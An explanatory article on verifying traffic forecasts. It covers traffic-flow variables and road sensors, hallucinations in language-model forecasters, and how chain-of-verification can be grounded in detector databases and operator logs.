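# Checking Model Predictions Against Sensor Data: Chain-of-Verification and Traffic Forecasting

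## Traffic forecasts, spurious predictions and independent evidence

Checking a traffic model's predictions usually means comparing them with data recorded by instruments on the road or by vehicles travelling along it. Another kind of check, which takes fewer resources, has the model question its own answer. Both aim to catch spurious predictions, which are outputs that state a condition or event that does not exist, such as a jam on a free-flowing road or the closure of an open one. On Tuesday 10 March 2026, Google Maps showed the southbound A3 motorway near Wiesbaden, in western Germany, as closed between Niedernhausen and the Wiesbaden interchange for more than half a day, although the road was open. Large numbers of drivers left the motorway to follow supposed detours, and rush-hour traffic in the city suffered badly. In *False Report Circulated for Hours*, a press release from the State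 Capital of Wiesbaden, the head of the transport department, Andreas Kowol, objected above all to how long Google took to correct the map and wanted such corrections made within minutes.

Thubron (2025) reports in *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed* that for around two hours on 29 May 2025, at the start of the Ascension holiday break, Google Maps showed major roads across Germany as closed. Drivers who left the motorways caused jams on smaller roads, while Apple Maps, Waze and traffic reports all showed the motorways moving freely.

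The city gave no cause for the March error, and Google cited only a "technical issue" in May, so there are no grounds for blaming a forecasting model in either case. Google's map information comes from third-party providers, public sources and users, according to a spokesperson's statement in Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* (2025). A false closure could enter through any of these without a model predicting it. Still, a false output affects drivers the same way wherever it started, and in May they could have found evidence against it in another app.

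### What a traffic forecast contains

A traffic forecast gives the state of a road at a named place and a later time, computed from earlier measurements there and nearby. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, treat the task as a function, which in simplified notation reads:

$$\hat{Y} = f(X, E)$$

X holds the measurements from every location over the last T time steps. E holds outside factors such as weather or public events, which many forecasters leave out. The result, Ŷ, is a predicted value for each location at each of the next H steps. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is issued and the moment it predicts.

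The models in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues, 2026) take twelve readings at five-minute intervals and predict the next twelve, from five minutes to an hour ahead. They predict three quantities for each sensor, so a network of 100 sensors produces 3,600 predictions per run, any of which can be wrong.

The models in *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) work in whole hours. They take the last three hours of detector readings and return two speeds for every stretch of road, one for the present hour and one for the next. Estimating the present state is called nowcasting. On a stretch without a detector, the "current speed" on a map may be a model's output, just as a forecast is, though most people would take it for a measurement.

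On a hypothetical ring road, a system forecasts at 16:30 that northbound traffic between junctions 4 and 5 will be moving at 20 km/h at 17:00, a horizon of thirty minutes. At 17:00, traffic there is moving at 90 km/h, so the jam was a spurious prediction.

### Flow, speed, density and occupancy

Flow, density, mean speed and occupancy describe the state of a road. Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a point per unit of time, density is the number of vehicles per unit length of road, and occupancy is the share of time during which a vehicle covers the detector. *Microscopic and macroscopic traffic flow variables*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives the relation q = ku, where q is flow, k is density and u is mean speed. The figures below apply these definitions to one lane of the ring road at 17:00, first as it was and then as the forecast predicted, with the same flow in both cases.

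| Quantity | Free-flowing lane | Jammed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Flow (q) | 1,200 vehicles per hour | 1,200 vehicles per hour |
| Mean speed (u) | 90 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Density (k) | about 13 vehicles per km | 60 vehicles per km |
| Occupancy (o) | about 9% | 39% |

A checker therefore cannot distinguish the jam from the open road by vehicle count alone. It needs the speed, or the density or occupancy alongside the flow.

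Density is hard to measure because a detector at a single point cannot count the vehicles along a stretch of road. Occupancy serves as a substitute and can also be used to estimate speed. A passing vehicle covers the detector for as long as it takes to travel its own length plus the length of the detection zone. If L is the average of that combined length, then o = qL/u, so u = qL/o. With L at 6.5 metres, a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour and an occupancy of 39% give a speed of 20 km/h, as in the table.

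A chapter hosted by the University of Idaho traces this kind of calculation to Athol in 1965 and explains that road operators resorted to it because measuring speed directly takes two detectors at every station, which costs more than one. The estimate is only as good as the assumed length. If lorries double the average L and nobody adjusts the formula, the calculated speed is half the true speed, so a lane running at 90 km/h is recorded as 45 km/h.

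Even when a detector measures each vehicle's speed correctly, the reported speed depends on which average the operator uses. Suppose half the vehicles that pass a detector travel at 40 km/h and half at 120 km/h. Their ordinary average, the time mean, is 80 km/h. The relation q = ku uses the average over the vehicles present on a stretch of road at one moment, where slow vehicles count more because they stay on the stretch longer. In steady traffic, that average equals the harmonic mean of the speeds at the detector, which is 60 km/h here. A forecast of 60 km/h and a record of 80 km/h could therefore both be right if they use different averages.

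### Where the measurements come from

The inductive loop is the oldest of the widely used traffic sensors. It is a coil of wire in the road surface that carries a low-voltage alternating current, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). The metal of a passing vehicle changes the coil's inductance, and roadside electronics register the change. A single loop measures flow and occupancy, and two loops a known distance apart also measure speed, from the time a vehicle takes to travel between them. *MCST-Mamba* (2025), which presents a forecasting model, describes both measuring speed with dual loops and deriving it from single ones, so a dataset's "speed" column may contain measured or derived values.

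Loops work in darkness and bad weather and often last as long as the pavement, ten to twenty years, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025). They also count accurately if they are properly installed, calibrated and maintained. *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models* (2026) reports that England has 19,364 detectors, whose readings are published by their operator, National Highways. The study uses 498 of them, which recorded speed and volume every fifteen minutes through 2019. Their time-mean speed was 60.6 miles per hour (about 98 km/h).

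According to the same study, counts from a single loop are noisy even over fifteen minutes, because much of the change between intervals comes from the chance arrival of vehicles. On the ring road, a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour averages 100 every five minutes. If vehicles arrived independently, the count would typically vary by about ten either way even if traffic conditions stayed the same.

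Cameras are the other familiar roadside source. Software finds the vehicles in the picture and calculates flow and speed from their movement, though fog or glare can obscure the view. FHWA's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) covers these video image processors alongside loops, magnetometers and microwave radar.

Vehicles and phones can also supply traffic measurements. A phone that reports its position every few seconds reveals how fast it is moving, and engineers call a vehicle that reports in this way a probe vehicle. *Cellular Predictions on the Move* (2026), which uses road traffic to forecast the load on mobile networks, notes that connected vehicles can collect much the same flow and speed data as roadside equipment. However, a loop registers nearly every vehicle at one place, while probes cover many places and only some of the vehicles. Probes are therefore better evidence of speed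 than of flow, and a quiet road at night may have none.

Even together, the two sources leave most of the road unobserved. *PMA-Diffusion* (2025), a method for filling in the gaps, treats a motorway as a grid of road segments and time steps, and assumes that typically only a small fraction of the cells contain a measurement. With a loop every two kilometres and segments of 100 metres, loops would cover one segment in twenty. Whether anyone can check a forecast jam against a measurement therefore depends first on where the jam is.

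### Hallucination and ordinary forecasting error

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Karim and colleagues review several ways researchers have applied such models to traffic. One system, xTP-LLM, turns flow readings, weather and holidays into sentences, which a language model uses to produce the forecast. In other systems, such as TrafficGPT, the language model chooses a specialised program, runs it and describes the result.

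A hallucination is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Training rewards likely text, which need not be true. The sentence "a lorry has overturned near junction 5" resembles thousands of real traffic bulletins, whether or not a lorry has overturned that day. Karim and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to stale or shallow knowledge. A model without access to outside records answers only from what it learned in training. This is a severe handicap for traffic, since almost everything worth knowing about a road at 17:00 happened after training ended.

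Statistical forecasters usually make a different kind of error. They predict one number for each place, time and quantity in a fixed set, and each number is off by some amount. An operator can average these errors over thousands of past forecasts and decide how much error to tolerate. Hamad and colleagues adopt a limit of 10%, which a guide for US transport agencies gives as the common upper bound for errors in speed and throughput in traffic management and planning. By that standard, a forecast of 84 km/h for a road where traffic moves at 90 km/h is usable, because it is off by only about 7%.

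The overturned lorry cannot be measured on such a scale, because it either exists or does not. A language model can also invent a junction, or a reading from a detector that nobody installed. A purely numerical forecaster cannot invent any of these, because its output has no place for them.

A traffic forecaster can predict a spurious jam without hallucinating. Much of what it learns is routine, such as the usual speed on a road at a given hour, and these patterns often predict speeds well. In *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting*, hourly speeds on the training days differed from each road's average for that hour with a standard deviation of only 4.75 miles per hour. If the ring road jams at 17:00 on most weekdays, a forecaster may predict the usual jam on an afternoon when it doesn't form. A language model that forecasts numbers can make this error and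 can also hallucinate. Rounding is a third possible source of error, because converting continuous readings into text can discard information before the forecast begins.

### Self-checks and external checks

A self-check uses only the model's own knowledge or its repeated answers. For example, someone might ask the model the same question five times and distrust an answer that keeps changing, or ask it to look for mistakes in its draft. An external check compares a claim (one statement that can be true or false on its own) with a record the model did not produce, such as the loop readings between junctions 4 and 5.

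In chain-of-verification (CoVe), a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test it, answers them separately and revises the draft. In its original form, CoVe is a self-check, because the model answers the questions from its own knowledge and uses no outside records at any step.

That is enough to catch some errors. Suppose the draft about the ring road gives a flow of 1,200 vehicles per hour in one lane, a speed of 20 km/h and a density of 13 vehicles per kilometre. Flow should equal density times speed, but 13 times 20 is 260, so a model can tell by arithmetic alone that the three figures are inconsistent. It may also recall that the ring road has no junction 9. But it can't use arithmetic or recall to check whether traffic is crawling this afternoon. A model that has learned to associate five o'clock with jams may give the same wrong answer every time, and that consistency can be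 mistaken for confirmation.

The loop readings would settle the question if they exist and are sound, but detectors can also fail. A second map service that draws on the same faulty feed would show the same error. A speed forecast for 17:00 cannot be compared with the measured speed until then, so at 16:30 a checker can test only what the forecast states or implies about the present. The false closure of the A3 could have been checked at the time because it concerned the current state of the road. A working detector on the stretch shown as closed, reporting every five minutes, would have continued to count vehicles there.

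The two approaches are easy to combine if the model drafts a response and writes verification questions as before, but sensor records supply the answers. Karim and colleagues describe a chatbot, TP-GPT, that has one of the necessary parts. It turns plain-language questions into queries on a large real-time traffic database. They also describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant records and adds them to the model's input before it writes. Retrieval gives the model better material, but by itself it does not test the finished answer, and a model can misreport a figure it has just received.

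In the ring-road case, one verification question would be "What mean speed did the northbound detectors between junctions 4 and 5 record from 16:55 to 17:00?" The database returns 90 km/h, so the revised answer omits the jam. The result still depends on the language model, which writes the question and interprets the reply. If the question had been about the southbound carriageway, where traffic was crawling, the records would have appeared to confirm a northbound jam that did not exist.

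## Breaking a forecast into claims that can be checked

A language-model traffic forecaster can output predicted numbers, a structured record that holds them, and written explanations. Researchers usually test the numbers against later readings. They have tested the explanations far less, although an explanation can mention a lane closure or crash that never happened.

### What the forecasters produce

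*Towards Explainable Traffic Flow Prediction with Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes xTP-LLM, the forecaster that takes in traffic data written as sentences. The team trained Meta's Llama 2 on hourly flows from 1,000 sensors in California in 2018. The system outputs a flow prediction for the next twelve hours and an explanation of that prediction. On data from 2019, its average error was 21.91 vehicles and its average percentage error was 11.01%.

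At first, the explanations often failed to fit the predicted numbers. Guo and colleagues blame the training, which scored only the numbers. They therefore added to the prompt two or three sample explanations that ChatGPT had written when given the true flows. This helped the text agree with the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. The evidence for the explanations is four worked cases, which nobody scored. In one of them, the model suggests that rain might cause congestion and lead to a peak around midday. Adding weather data to a prompt that already contained the date lowered the average error from 30.87 to 28.35 vehicles. Weather data therefore helps the model's forecasts in general, but the study did not test whether rain delayed the peak on that day.

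*FedLLM* (Kaur, Sehra and Ebrahimi, 2026) forecasts traffic flow 15, 30, 45 and 60 minutes ahead on motorways in Orange County, California. Its model learns from four stretches of road without pooling the data, so separate road agencies could train it together and keep their readings private. The model returns its forecasts in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read directly. The fields give the four predicted flows, their average, a trend label such as "increasing", the sensor's number, the time and three kinds of explanation. The average error was 15.07 vehicles per fifteen minutes overall, with 10.56 for the 15-minute forecasts and 19.70 for the 60-minute forecasts. The average percentage error was 21.84%.

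The researchers again scored only the numbers. The explanations in the training data agreed with the readings because fixed rules produced them from those readings, but the trained model's own explanations are not guaranteed to agree. The paper's sample output covers a sensor on State Route 55 at 04:15 on a Wednesday in July 2019. It gives a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.01 in one place and 0.11 in another, and does not indicate that the two refer to different data. The value calculated from the twelve recent readings in the prompt is 0.11. The output also says that three neighbouring sensors showed comparable behaviour, although one of them had recorded 0, 23, 111 and 0 vehicles over the past hour. A program could catch both errors using only the readings in the prompt.

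Kaur and colleagues also lightly adjusted the target values, because early versions of the model sometimes predicted flat or near-zero flows. They do not make clear whether they adjusted the test values in the same way. If they did, the reported accuracy partly measures agreement with adjusted values.

In *CrossTrafficLLM*, Du, Shao and colleagues (2026) combine speed forecasts for 1,260 road segments in Beijing with a written list of closures, roadworks and accidents. The average speed error was 3.25 at 20 minutes, 3.37 at 40 minutes and 3.55 at an hour, presumably in km/h, though they give no unit. Unlike the other two groups, they scored the text by comparing its wording with a reference bulletin. The text scored 89.64 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

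A high score of this kind can hide errors that matter to a driver. In the example Du and colleagues print, the reference bulletin lists 21 events and the model lists 19, of which 16 match. The model omits two closures, gets two road names wrong (for example, Wufan Road instead of Wudian Road) and reports Dexian Road as closed when it only has roadworks. That last error barely lowers the score because it changes only a word or two in a long bulletin, yet it is the same kind of error as the false closure of the A3. Some closures also last for weeks. Wufang Bridge is closed in sample bulletins for both 1 and 21 January 2022, so a program that repeated the previous bulletin might also score well. Du and colleagues do not report that comparison.

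### One bulletin, four claims

Counting errors event by event, as in the Beijing example, requires first splitting the text into claims. Suppose that on another afternoon on the hypothetical ring road, a model writes at 16:45 that northbound traffic between junctions 4 and 5 is down to 38 km/h because a lane is closed, and that it will be 25 km/h at 17:15. This bulletin and the readings and log entries that go with it are invented. The bulletin contains four claims, which become testable at different times.

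| Claim | Evidence | Earliest test |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic is moving at 38 km/h | Detector readings | At once |
| A lane is closed | The road operator's log or a camera | At once, if the log is up to date or a camera covers the lane |
| The closure is slowing the traffic | Time and place of the slowdown, other events nearby | Partly at once, perhaps never fully |
| Traffic will be moving at 25 km/h at 17:15 | Detector readings | 17:15 |

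A single verdict on the whole bulletin would not show which part was wrong. If the detectors show 38 km/h and every lane is open, the model predicted the speed correctly but gave a false reason for it.

The present speed is the easiest claim to check. Detectors that report every five minutes will have a reading for 16:40 to 16:45, which a program can compare with 38 km/h straight away. The words "down to" also imply that traffic was faster before, which the program can check against readings from earlier in the afternoon.

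An operator's log can establish that a lane is closed, which a speed reading cannot. *How LLMs React to Industrial Spatio-Temporal Data?* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a log for public transport in Vienna. Each entry has a description, the lines affected and three times: when the control centre received the report, when the disruption began and when it ended. In the paper's sample entry, the end time is blank and, according to the description, no end was in sight. On the ring road, a blank end time could mean that the lane is still closed or that nobody has updated the log.

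A closure can outlast its announced end time, so that time is not a safe substitute for the actual one. *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (Fang, Zha and Di, 2025) cites a detour around roadworks on 34th Street in New York. The alert said the detour would last until 5 am, but the all-clear came at 9:23 am. A checker that relied on the alert would have treated the detour as over more than four hours too early. The lack of a log entry is also only weak evidence that a lane is open, since a car may have broken down there five minutes ago. A camera can show whether the lane is open if it covers the lane and a person or program interprets the picture correctly.

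The cause is harder to test. Even if the speed matches the detector readings and the closure appears in the log, traffic might be slow because it always is at 16:45 on weekdays, or because of a crash further along. Speed readings can refute the claim more easily than they can prove it. If the operator closed the lane at 16:20 and traffic had already slowed to 40 km/h by 16:05, the closure did not start the slowdown. The model's explanation becomes more likely if the speed fell just after 16:20, only on the approach to the closed lane, and to well below the usual level for that hour. But a lorry that broke down at the same spot would produce much the same readings, and might be why the operator closed the lane.

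*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites Sarkar's argument that a model asked to explain its prediction generates the explanation by the same process as the prediction, with no access to information about how it made the prediction. The explanation is therefore another claim to test and does not count as evidence for the forecast.

An explanation can also describe the model accurately and still be false about the road. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. If a model forecasts slow traffic whenever its input mentions a closure, then "because a lane is closed" is a faithful explanation, even when the closure notice is out of date. When Guo and colleagues added a fictional accident at 10 pm to a prompt, the predicted flow fell from 530 to 430 vehicles. The model evidently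 responds to reports of accidents, but because this accident never happened, the experiment cannot show whether the model responds by the right amount. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025), which applies language models to crash reports, calls verifying the correctness of explanations an ongoing challenge.

Before 17:15, a checker can test the premises of the 25 km/h forecast. If every lane is open, the stated reason for the forecast is wrong, though traffic may still slow down for another reason. The checker can also check whether the figure is plausible, for example by looking up how often traffic on that stretch has been that slow at that hour, or has slowed by 13 km/h in half an hour. An unusual forecast deserves a second look, but the checker cannot reject it just for being unusual, because unusual jams do happen.

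The bulletin may change the outcome. If enough drivers read it and leave the ring road, traffic at 17:15 might move at 50 km/h. The forecast would then be wrong about 17:15, though it might have come true if nobody had read the bulletin.

### What a program needs to know

A program needs the road segment, direction, time window, quantity and unit to look up the right reading. To judge the result, it also needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match. For the current speed, the bulletin gives the segment, direction, quantity and unit, but no tolerance. It also does not specify whether 38 km/h is the speed over the last minute or the last quarter of an hour, or whether it is the average for the whole segment or the speed at its slowest point. A complete version might read: "The mean speed across all northbound detectors between junctions 4 and 5 from 16:40 to 16:45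 was 38 km/h, within 10%."

The operator should choose the tolerance before seeing the reading, because afterwards it is tempting to widen it until the forecast passes. When Fang and colleagues tested predictions of how long disruptions to New York's public transport would last, they counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a set margin, such as five minutes, since few predictions are right to the minute. By that measure, their method was 35% better than the strongest alternative. Conventional regression models had a lower average error, however, so the ranking of the methods depended on the measure used.

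FedLLM's record is nearly complete. It includes a timestamp and identifies the sensor, whose entry in the road agency's database gives the road and direction. The predicted flows refer to four fixed horizons, but their unit appears only in the prompt. Suppose the first predicted flow, 73 vehicles per fifteen minutes, was exactly right. A program that read it as an hourly figure would compare it with the true flow of 292 vehicles per hour and flag the correct forecast as wrong.

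Vague wording can't be tested because it lacks these details. "Heavy traffic" may mean 70 km/h to one driver and 20 km/h to another, so no reading can contradict it. FedLLM's sample output describes a rise in flow as "strengthening traffic conditions", which could mean traffic is getting better or worse. Words such as "might" have a similar effect. In the xTP-LLM example, the statement that rain might cause congestion holds whether or not the congestion appears.

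A threshold makes a descriptive word testable. For example, FedLLM's sample output refers to a "free-flow regime (<40% of typical capacity)", which a program can test if it knows the capacity. The same output describes congestion as "moderate", based on a ratio of 0.272. That ratio summarises the sensor's long-term record. At 04:15 that morning, the four-lane road was carrying only 47 vehicles every fifteen minutes. If the claim has no time window, a reader would probably take "moderate" to describe the road at that moment.

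If a checker skips every statement it cannot test, a vague model can appear more reliable than a precise one. The checker should therefore report how many statements it skipped, especially since it will not catch any false ones among them.

### Errors about places and times

A complete claim can still give the wrong place or time, and language models often made such errors in early tests. Li and colleagues collected 99,869 records of disruptions to Vienna's trams, buses and underground between 2013 and 2023. They asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 3 70B, four questions about places and ten about times. A typical place question was whether any disruption would affect a trip from Schönbrunn Palace to the Musikverein concert hall on 21 November 2023. One time question was which three events had lasted longest.

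The models answered 22.22% of the place questions and 5.5% of the time questions correctly, counting partly correct answers as errors. The published results table shows six correct answers out of 90 on the time questions, or 6.7%, but the difference hardly matters. Although the database is large, the results rest on only fourteen questions, so they are better evidence that these models often failed than of the exact failure rate.

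Some of the errors were inventions. TinyLlama, a much smaller model that Li and colleagues tested separately, listed "Schönbrunn Palace Tables" among the ten most disrupted stations, with four incidents. It also listed Rotkreuzplatz with ten incidents, the same name and number the prompt had used as an example of the answer format. Checking the answers against a list of Vienna's stations would have exposed such names, just as a list of junctions would expose an invented junction on the ring road.

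With retrieval, GPT-4 gave more relevant answers and stopped naming stations that did not exist, but it got none of the four place questions right, compared with two without retrieval. For the trip from Schönbrunn, it warned of disruptions on the U1, U3 and U6 underground lines, although the shortest route used the U4, which had no disruption that affected the trip. The warning was wrong even if every disruption it listed was genuine. To catch the error, a checker would have to test whether the disruptions affected this trip, as well as compare them with the log.

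Li and colleagues also tried to make the answers more stable. They scored GPT-4's answers on a ten-point scale by how closely they matched the model's own answer at its least random setting. Translating the German records into English raised the score by about 1.3 points, but the score didn't measure how often the answers were true.

Newer models have replaced all nine, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Vienna test with current ones. Results on related tasks suggest that models have improved. On *AccidentBench* (2025), which includes questions about time and space in vehicle accidents, GPT-5 scored 63.0 on one set of questions and the older GPT-4o scored 50.5.

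In *OmniTraffic*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on questions about images of road junctions, including how many lanes there were and how queues changed over time. The best model answered 72.4% correctly, compared with 92.9% for people. Stronger models have come out since. The task also cannot be compared directly with the Vienna one, which involves searching years of written records instead of looking at pictures. It is closer to spotting a closed lane on the ring road by camera. However, the questions about special events such as accidents and roadworks used only simulated images, so the scores do not measure how well a model would recognise a closed lane in real footage.

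## How chain-of-verification works and what it first showed

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues at Meta AI and ETH Zürich introduced chain-of-verification (CoVe) in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). In their version, the model checked its own answers without using outside sources.

### From draft to revision

The paper's main example starts with a request to name some politicians born in New York City. In the first step, the model writes a draft, and ChatGPT's listed Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. In the second step, the model uses the request and the draft to write questions that test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the third, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens (part of New York City) and Bloomberg in Boston. In the fourth, it uses the draft, questions and answers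 to write a revised list, which keeps Trump and drops Clinton and Bloomberg.

Each step is an ordinary prompt. The main test model, Llama 65B, had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts included worked examples for it to imitate. In the biography task, the prompt for the last step introduces the model's own answers with the words "From another source", which presumably makes the model more likely to compare them with the draft.

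After a failed check, the model may delete a claim it could have corrected. In another of the paper's examples, the draft mentions the "de facto secession" of Texas from Mexico in "the 1835 Texas Revolution". The model generates a question about when Texas seceded, answers 1836 and removes the whole clause. The clause was imprecise at worst. It dated the revolution, which did begin in October 1835, but the question was about Texas's declaration of independence the following March.

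The ring-road bulletin from 16:45 says that northbound traffic between junctions 4 and 5 is down to 38 km/h because a lane is closed. For the present speed and the lane closure, CoVe might ask:

- What was the mean speed of northbound traffic between junctions 4 and 5 from 16:40 to 16:45?
- Which northbound lanes between junctions 4 and 5 were open at 16:45?

Both questions leave out the bulletin's answer. A question like "Is traffic moving at 38 km/h?" would give the model the speed from the draft.

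### Hiding the draft

A language model is more likely to repeat a false statement that is already in its context. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared four variants of CoVe, which differ mainly in what the model can see while it answers the verification questions.

| Variant | What the model sees while answering |
|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, the questions and its earlier answers |
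| Two-step | The questions and its earlier answers, but not the draft |
| Factored | One question at a time, with no draft and no other answers |
| Factor+revise | The same as factored; a separate prompt then compares each answer with the draft |

In the joint variant, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in its context. If the draft gives a speed of 38 km/h, the model can easily repeat that figure when it answers the question about speed. The two-step variant removes the draft before the model answers, but one answer can still influence the next. A model that has just answered "38 km/h" may be more inclined to say that a lane is closed, because closures and slow traffic often appear together in text. The factored variant also prevents this by giving each question its own prompt.

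The model still has to compare its answers with the draft. In the first three variants, it does this while rewriting the text. Factor+revise makes the comparison a separate task, in which the model labels each fact as consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent with the answer. The model has to see the draft's claim to do this, but only after it has given its answer.

A verification question can also reveal the draft's answer, and the model may then agree with it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly gave 29 July 1957. When they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named the Washington hospital where he was born. In a test on lists using the factored variant, open questions gave a precision (the share of listed entries that were correct)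 of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for yes/no questions. The test had only 55 list questions, so the gap could partly be chance, but ChatGPT's answers show how such a gap could arise.

### The 2023 results

The researchers tested Llama 65B on four tasks. Two required lists, such as politicians born in Boston (from Wikidata) or endemic orchids of Vietnam (from Wikipedia's categories). The third, MultiSpanQA, had 418 questions that each needed several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. In the fourth, the model wrote short biographies, and a separate language model with access to retrieved text estimated the percentage of stated facts that were true.

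| Task and measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Wikipedia category lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | not tested |
| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 | not tested |
| Biographies, fact score | 55.9 | 60.8 | not tested | 63.7 | 71.4 |

Every variant scored higher than the draft, and hiding the draft worked better than leaving it in view wherever the researchers compared the two. It is less clear that the questions need separate prompts, since the two-step variant did better than the factored one on the Wikidata lists. The largest gain in the biographies came from the separate comparison step, which added 7.7 points to the factored score.

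Much of the improvement came from saying less. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step variant cut the number of wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also cut the correct ones from 0.59 to 0.38. Over the 56 questions, that is about 127 fewer wrong names and 12 fewer correct ones. The model lost more than a third of its correct entries, and nearly two-thirds of what remained was still wrong. (The published counts for the Wikipedia category lists are no help here, because the two-step counts imply a precision of 0.49 and the paper reports 0.21.)

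Factor+revise cut the number of facts per biography from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the fact scores suggests that true facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while false ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. By the same estimate, the factored variant kept only about 7.5 true facts, so the separate comparison seems to have preserved true facts as well as removing errors. Shorter text does not score much better by itself. When the researchers cut another model's biographies to ten sentences, its score rose by only 1.4 points.

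The results on MultiSpanQA were different. Of the two measures that F1 combines, precision rose from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, here the share of the expected answers that the model gave, rose from 0.38 to 0.46. The model must therefore have added correct answers as well as removing wrong ones.

Deleting a false road closure from a traffic bulletin spares drivers a detour, but deleting a real one sends them into a queue. Precision is calculated only from the items left in the bulletin, so it would not count the missing closure as an error.

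CoVe also takes more computing. In the worst case, factor+revise needs one prompt for the draft, one per sentence to plan questions and two per claim. The ring-road bulletin has one sentence and four claims, so it needs ten prompts instead of one. The model can answer the questions in parallel, so the delay grows less than the amount of computing.

### Why a model can catch its own errors

A model can correct a mistake using the same knowledge it had when it made the mistake. On the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in Llama's drafts were correct, but when the researchers asked about each name separately, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. It often had the right fact but did not use it when writing the list.

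The two tasks require different kinds of recall. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to go from a city to people, and few texts are organised that way. Almost any biography goes from a person to a city, which is the kind of recall needed to say where Michael Bloomberg was born. Writing a list also encourages the model to keep adding names, and a famous politician who lived in New York is a plausible next entry.

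The 70% figure may also explain much of the lost content. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for someone who belongs on the list, it will probably delete a correct entry. If that happened to 30% of the correct entries, their number would fall from 0.59 per question to about 0.41, close to the 0.38 that the researchers measured. Wrong answers matter less for entries that don't belong on the list, since a politician born in Chicago will be removed from the Boston list even if the model gives the birthplace as Detroit.

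CoVe can't help with a fact the model never learned, and Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how much it can improve answers. In their biography test, Llama with CoVe scored 71.4 overall, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI, which retrieves documents. PerplexityAI still did better on the rarest facts, which a model is least likely to have learned in training.

Without outside data, a model cannot know the current speed on a road, so it can only decline to answer, give a typical speed for that hour or make one up. Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), CoVe did not improve answers about chemical values that the models did not know.

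Newer models do benefit from CoVe on some other tasks. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested it without tools on a group of models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The average change ranged from a loss of 1.4 points on common-sense questions to a gain of 18.9 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The GPQA result needs caution because the models scored 18.6% without CoVe, while guessing would score about 25% on questions with the usual four options. Something other than ignorance, such as badly formatted answers, may have lowered their scores. A model can also work out the answers in most of these datasets by reasoning, but it cannot work out a traffic speed on the ring road that way.

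### Answering from a database

When a traffic database replaces the model's memory, only the third step changes: a query supplies each answer. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the question about speed could become:

```sql
SELECT AVG(speed_kmh) AS mean_speed, COUNT(speed_kmh) AS readings
FROM detector_readings
WHERE road = 'Ring road'
  AND direction = 'northbound'
  AND segment = 'J4-J5'
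  AND interval_end = '2026-05-12 16:45';
```

The query returns the average speed and the number of readings behind it. If no detector reported, the count is zero and the average is blank, so a program can distinguish missing data from a measured speed. A similar query on the operator's log would return any lane closures that began before 16:45 and had not ended by then.

Suppose the first query returns 38 km/h from four readings and the second finds no closure. The revised bulletin can keep the speed, but the reason it gave is now unsupported. The third step is now an external check, and the draft can no longer affect the answer to a query, because the database returns the same speed regardless of what is in the bulletin. The draft can still influence the query itself if the model sees the bulletin while writing the query. For output in a fixed format, such as the JSON records described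 earlier, a program could fill in the road, direction and time without the model.

*Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) describes a system that checks claims in this way and prints its queries so people can rerun them. In one example, Seattle's city attorney had said property crime and violent crime both fell in 2024. The system wrote a query that counted incidents by year in the police department's public data. Property crimes had risen from 40,951 to 41,220 and violent crimes from 5,435 to 5,477, so the system labeled the claim inaccurate. On TabFact, a standard test using small Wikipedia tables, it classified 94.3% of claims correctly, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system.

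The system wrongly rejected a news report that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% over the summer. It had selected downtown incidents by neighbourhood name, but about half the entries in that column were blank. When Theologitis and Suciu gave it the original wording, which referred to the police's M sector, it found a fall from 105 incidents to 67, or 36%. The query ran without an error both times. A traffic claim about the road "between junctions 4 and 5" could be misjudged in the same way if half the detectors had no junction recorded, or if the database divided the road at different points.

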